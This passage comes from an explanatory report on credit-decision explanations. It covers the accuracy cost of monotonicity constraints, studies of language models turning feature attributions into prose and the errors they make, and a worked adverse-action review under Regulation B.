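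McBurnett and colleagues then compared NeuroDecision with an unconstrained network, and 99.79% of the reason codes differed in content or order. This is less serious than it sounds, because two different models will naturally give different lists, and a swap between the third and fourth reasons counts as a difference. Their individual examples are more persuasive. In one, the unconstrained network gave a consumer a better score for having a larger amount past due. They conclude that consumers who act on the constrained model's reasons will always improve their scores, but the constraint guarantees only that improving one factor won't make the score worse if everything else stays the same.

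Zest has the opposite commercial interest, because it sells complex models and their explanations. It argues that even simple credit models have dozens of features and need a computer to produce reasons, and that choosing an interpretable model almost always means giving up significant accuracy. It says lower accuracy particularly harms Black and Hispanic borrowers. Citing its own work with clients, Zest says lenders that switched to more accurate models have in many cases approved 40% more of these borrowers at the same risk.

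Zest also cites FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), in which the most faithful tools used versions of SHAP. The study evaluated Zest's tools, among others. According to FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), the project's supporters included JPMorgan Chase and the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth. University researchers helped run the tests, so the study is more independent than either company's paper. However, Zest concedes that the study neither used real underwriting models nor grouped features into reasons.

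*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) measures how much accuracy boosted models lose under monotonicity constraints. Koklev, an independent researcher with no obvious commercial interest, trained models with and without the constraints on five public datasets, using three software packages. The table gives the range across packages. Ranking accuracy is the chance that the model ranks a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter, and probability error is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities.

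| Dataset | Features constrained | Loss of ranking accuracy | Rise in probability error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3 of 8 | 0.0% to 0.1% | −0.2% to 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 6 of 10 | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 9 of 23 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.3% to 0.8% |
| German consumer credit | 4 of 20 | −0.5% to 1.1% | −0.7% to 1.9% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 41 of 64 | 2.0% to 2.9% | 12.7% to 13.0% |

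For consumer credit, the constraints reduced performance only slightly. The Lending Club result is weaker evidence than it seems because Koklev constrained only three features, but the model for the second dataset had constraints on most features and still performed almost as well as without them. The Polish result should concern lenders that set prices or reserves from predicted probabilities, because those probabilities became much less accurate even though the ranking worsened only slightly. Equifax's comparison on 45,000 European borrowers is consistent with the consumer results. Its constrained network had a Gini coefficient (a measure of ranking accuracy) of 0.421, compared with 0.424 for boosted trees.

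Switching to plain logistic regression can reduce accuracy much more. On 6,517 test loans, Pratama and Tseng's logistic regression missed 473 defaults and wrongly flagged 570 good borrowers, while boosted trees missed 410 and wrongly flagged 22. Zest's claim about accuracy is therefore right about some simple models but wrong about most of the constrained ones that Koklev tested. Neither study tested additive models with a readable curve for each feature, like the pneumonia model, which would be a fairer test of Rudin's proposal. A lender can check its own portfolio by training a constrained model and an additive one, then comparing their losses on recent loans with those of its current model.

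### Language models that write the explanation

Some lenders may prefer to keep a complex model and have a language model turn its attributions into prose. Geng and colleagues tested GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on Lending Club loans. When the language models were given the correct ranking of features and asked to return it as a list, they copied it perfectly in 2,999 of 3,000 outputs. The remaining output changed "delinquencies in past 2 years" to "past 2 months".

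Language models did badly when they had only the applicant's data and the predicted probability. When asked for the four most important features out of 24, they matched between 6% and 20% of the correct list for logistic regression and between 10% and 23% for boosted trees. Four features picked at random would match 17% on average. Two worked examples raised the best results to 52% and 38%, respectively. Newer language models may guess better, but without access to the credit model or its attributions, they are still guessing. A lender should therefore always compute the attribution first.

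The copying test produced only lists, and prose leaves more room for error. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model (2.7 billion parameters) the main attributions for an applicant who had an income of $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount. The model's text listed the applicant's age, income and purpose for the loan as increasing the risk, but all three had negative contributions. It omitted the size of the loan, which had by far the largest contribution. This is one case from a weak model, so it doesn't provide an error rate.

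*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found a similar pattern across several language models and datasets. Every model reported at least 90% of feature values correctly. In German credit data, however, the models often got the direction of a feature's effect wrong when a value that sounded bad, such as having no checking account, had lowered the risk score. Sometimes none of the main features supported the bad outcome a model had to explain, and two of the models then presented favourable features as risks. Reviewers would find this kind of error hard to notice because the invented reason is usually the one they would expect.

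A faithful explanation can also give poor guidance. If a request is denied for two reasons, someone who corrects only one may be refused again. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested language models' explanations of 210 requests, each denied for more than one reason. Ten small open models scored between 0.74 and 0.96 for fidelity, but between 0.23 and 0.70 for whether the explanation would help the person overcome the denial. Asking the models to list every reason raised the second score to between 0.55 and 0.91.

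Fluent text has the benefit of replacing technical labels with ordinary words. But it can also persuade, as the written explanation in the blood-order experiment seemed to do, and it would make a false reason just as persuasive.

Software can catch many of these errors before anyone reads the text. Pratama and Tseng propose checking that the text mentions only the features supplied, gives each direction correctly, and includes the largest contribution. Their faulty text would have failed all three checks. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses one language model to extract each feature's rank, direction and value from a text and compare them with the SHAP table, and another to suggest corrections. For refusal letters, fixed sentences that staff approve in advance seem even safer. A lender has a limited number of reasons to give, and gains little from wording them differently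 each time.

### One refusal taken through the checks

The simulated applicant described earlier has a seriously overdue account, uses about half of a card limit and has a 24-year credit history. The lender's documented reference is a random group of approved applicants just below the cutoff. Only missed payments (1.87) and file age (0.40) have positive contributions relative to that group, so the draft letter lists missed payments and length of credit history as the reasons.

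The reviewer now rescores the application with one change at a time. The references score 1.76 lower than the applicant on average and lie within 0.3 of the cutoff, so the applicant's score must fall by about 1.5 to 1.8 for approval. The falls in the table come from the simulation's formula for true risk. The fitted model was typically within about 0.25 of that formula on mixed records like these.

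| Change to the record | Fall in log odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 2.56 | Approve |
| Card balance paid off | 2.17 | Approve |
| Card utilisation cut to 27% | 1.13 | Refuse |
| Oldest account opened one year ago | 1.18 | Refuse |

Missed payments pass easily. They rank first, and removing them would reverse the decision. Their contribution is also positive when the lender uses the more similar references, so this reason holds for either reference group.

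File age also passes the rescoring test, since the applicant would get a better score with a much shorter credit history. Retraining probably wouldn't show a problem either, because the simulation builds this pattern into the true risk and any version of the model that fits the data well should learn it. The reason is faithful and probably stable, so only a reviewer who knows something about lending would find it odd enough to stop here.

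The reviewer should hold back this reason and send the case to a validator, but must not just delete it from the letter, because Regulation B does not let a lender omit a principal reason for looking odd. The validator must check whether the pattern also appears in the lender's repayment records, and whether 0.40 is large enough to count as a principal reason under a rule the lender wrote beforehand. If it is, the lender must either state the reason or reconsider the refusal, within the 30-day limit for notifying the applicant. A constraint that stopped a longer history from raising the predicted risk would have prevented the problem, but would have made the model somewhat less accurate if the pattern was real.

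The reviewer should report the cards separately to whoever maintains the reference policy. Paying them off would get the applicant approved, but the draft omits them, and they would come first in the list only with the more similar references. The reviewer should not switch references for one applicant, because reviewers who could choose a reference case by case could also choose whichever reasons looked least awkward.
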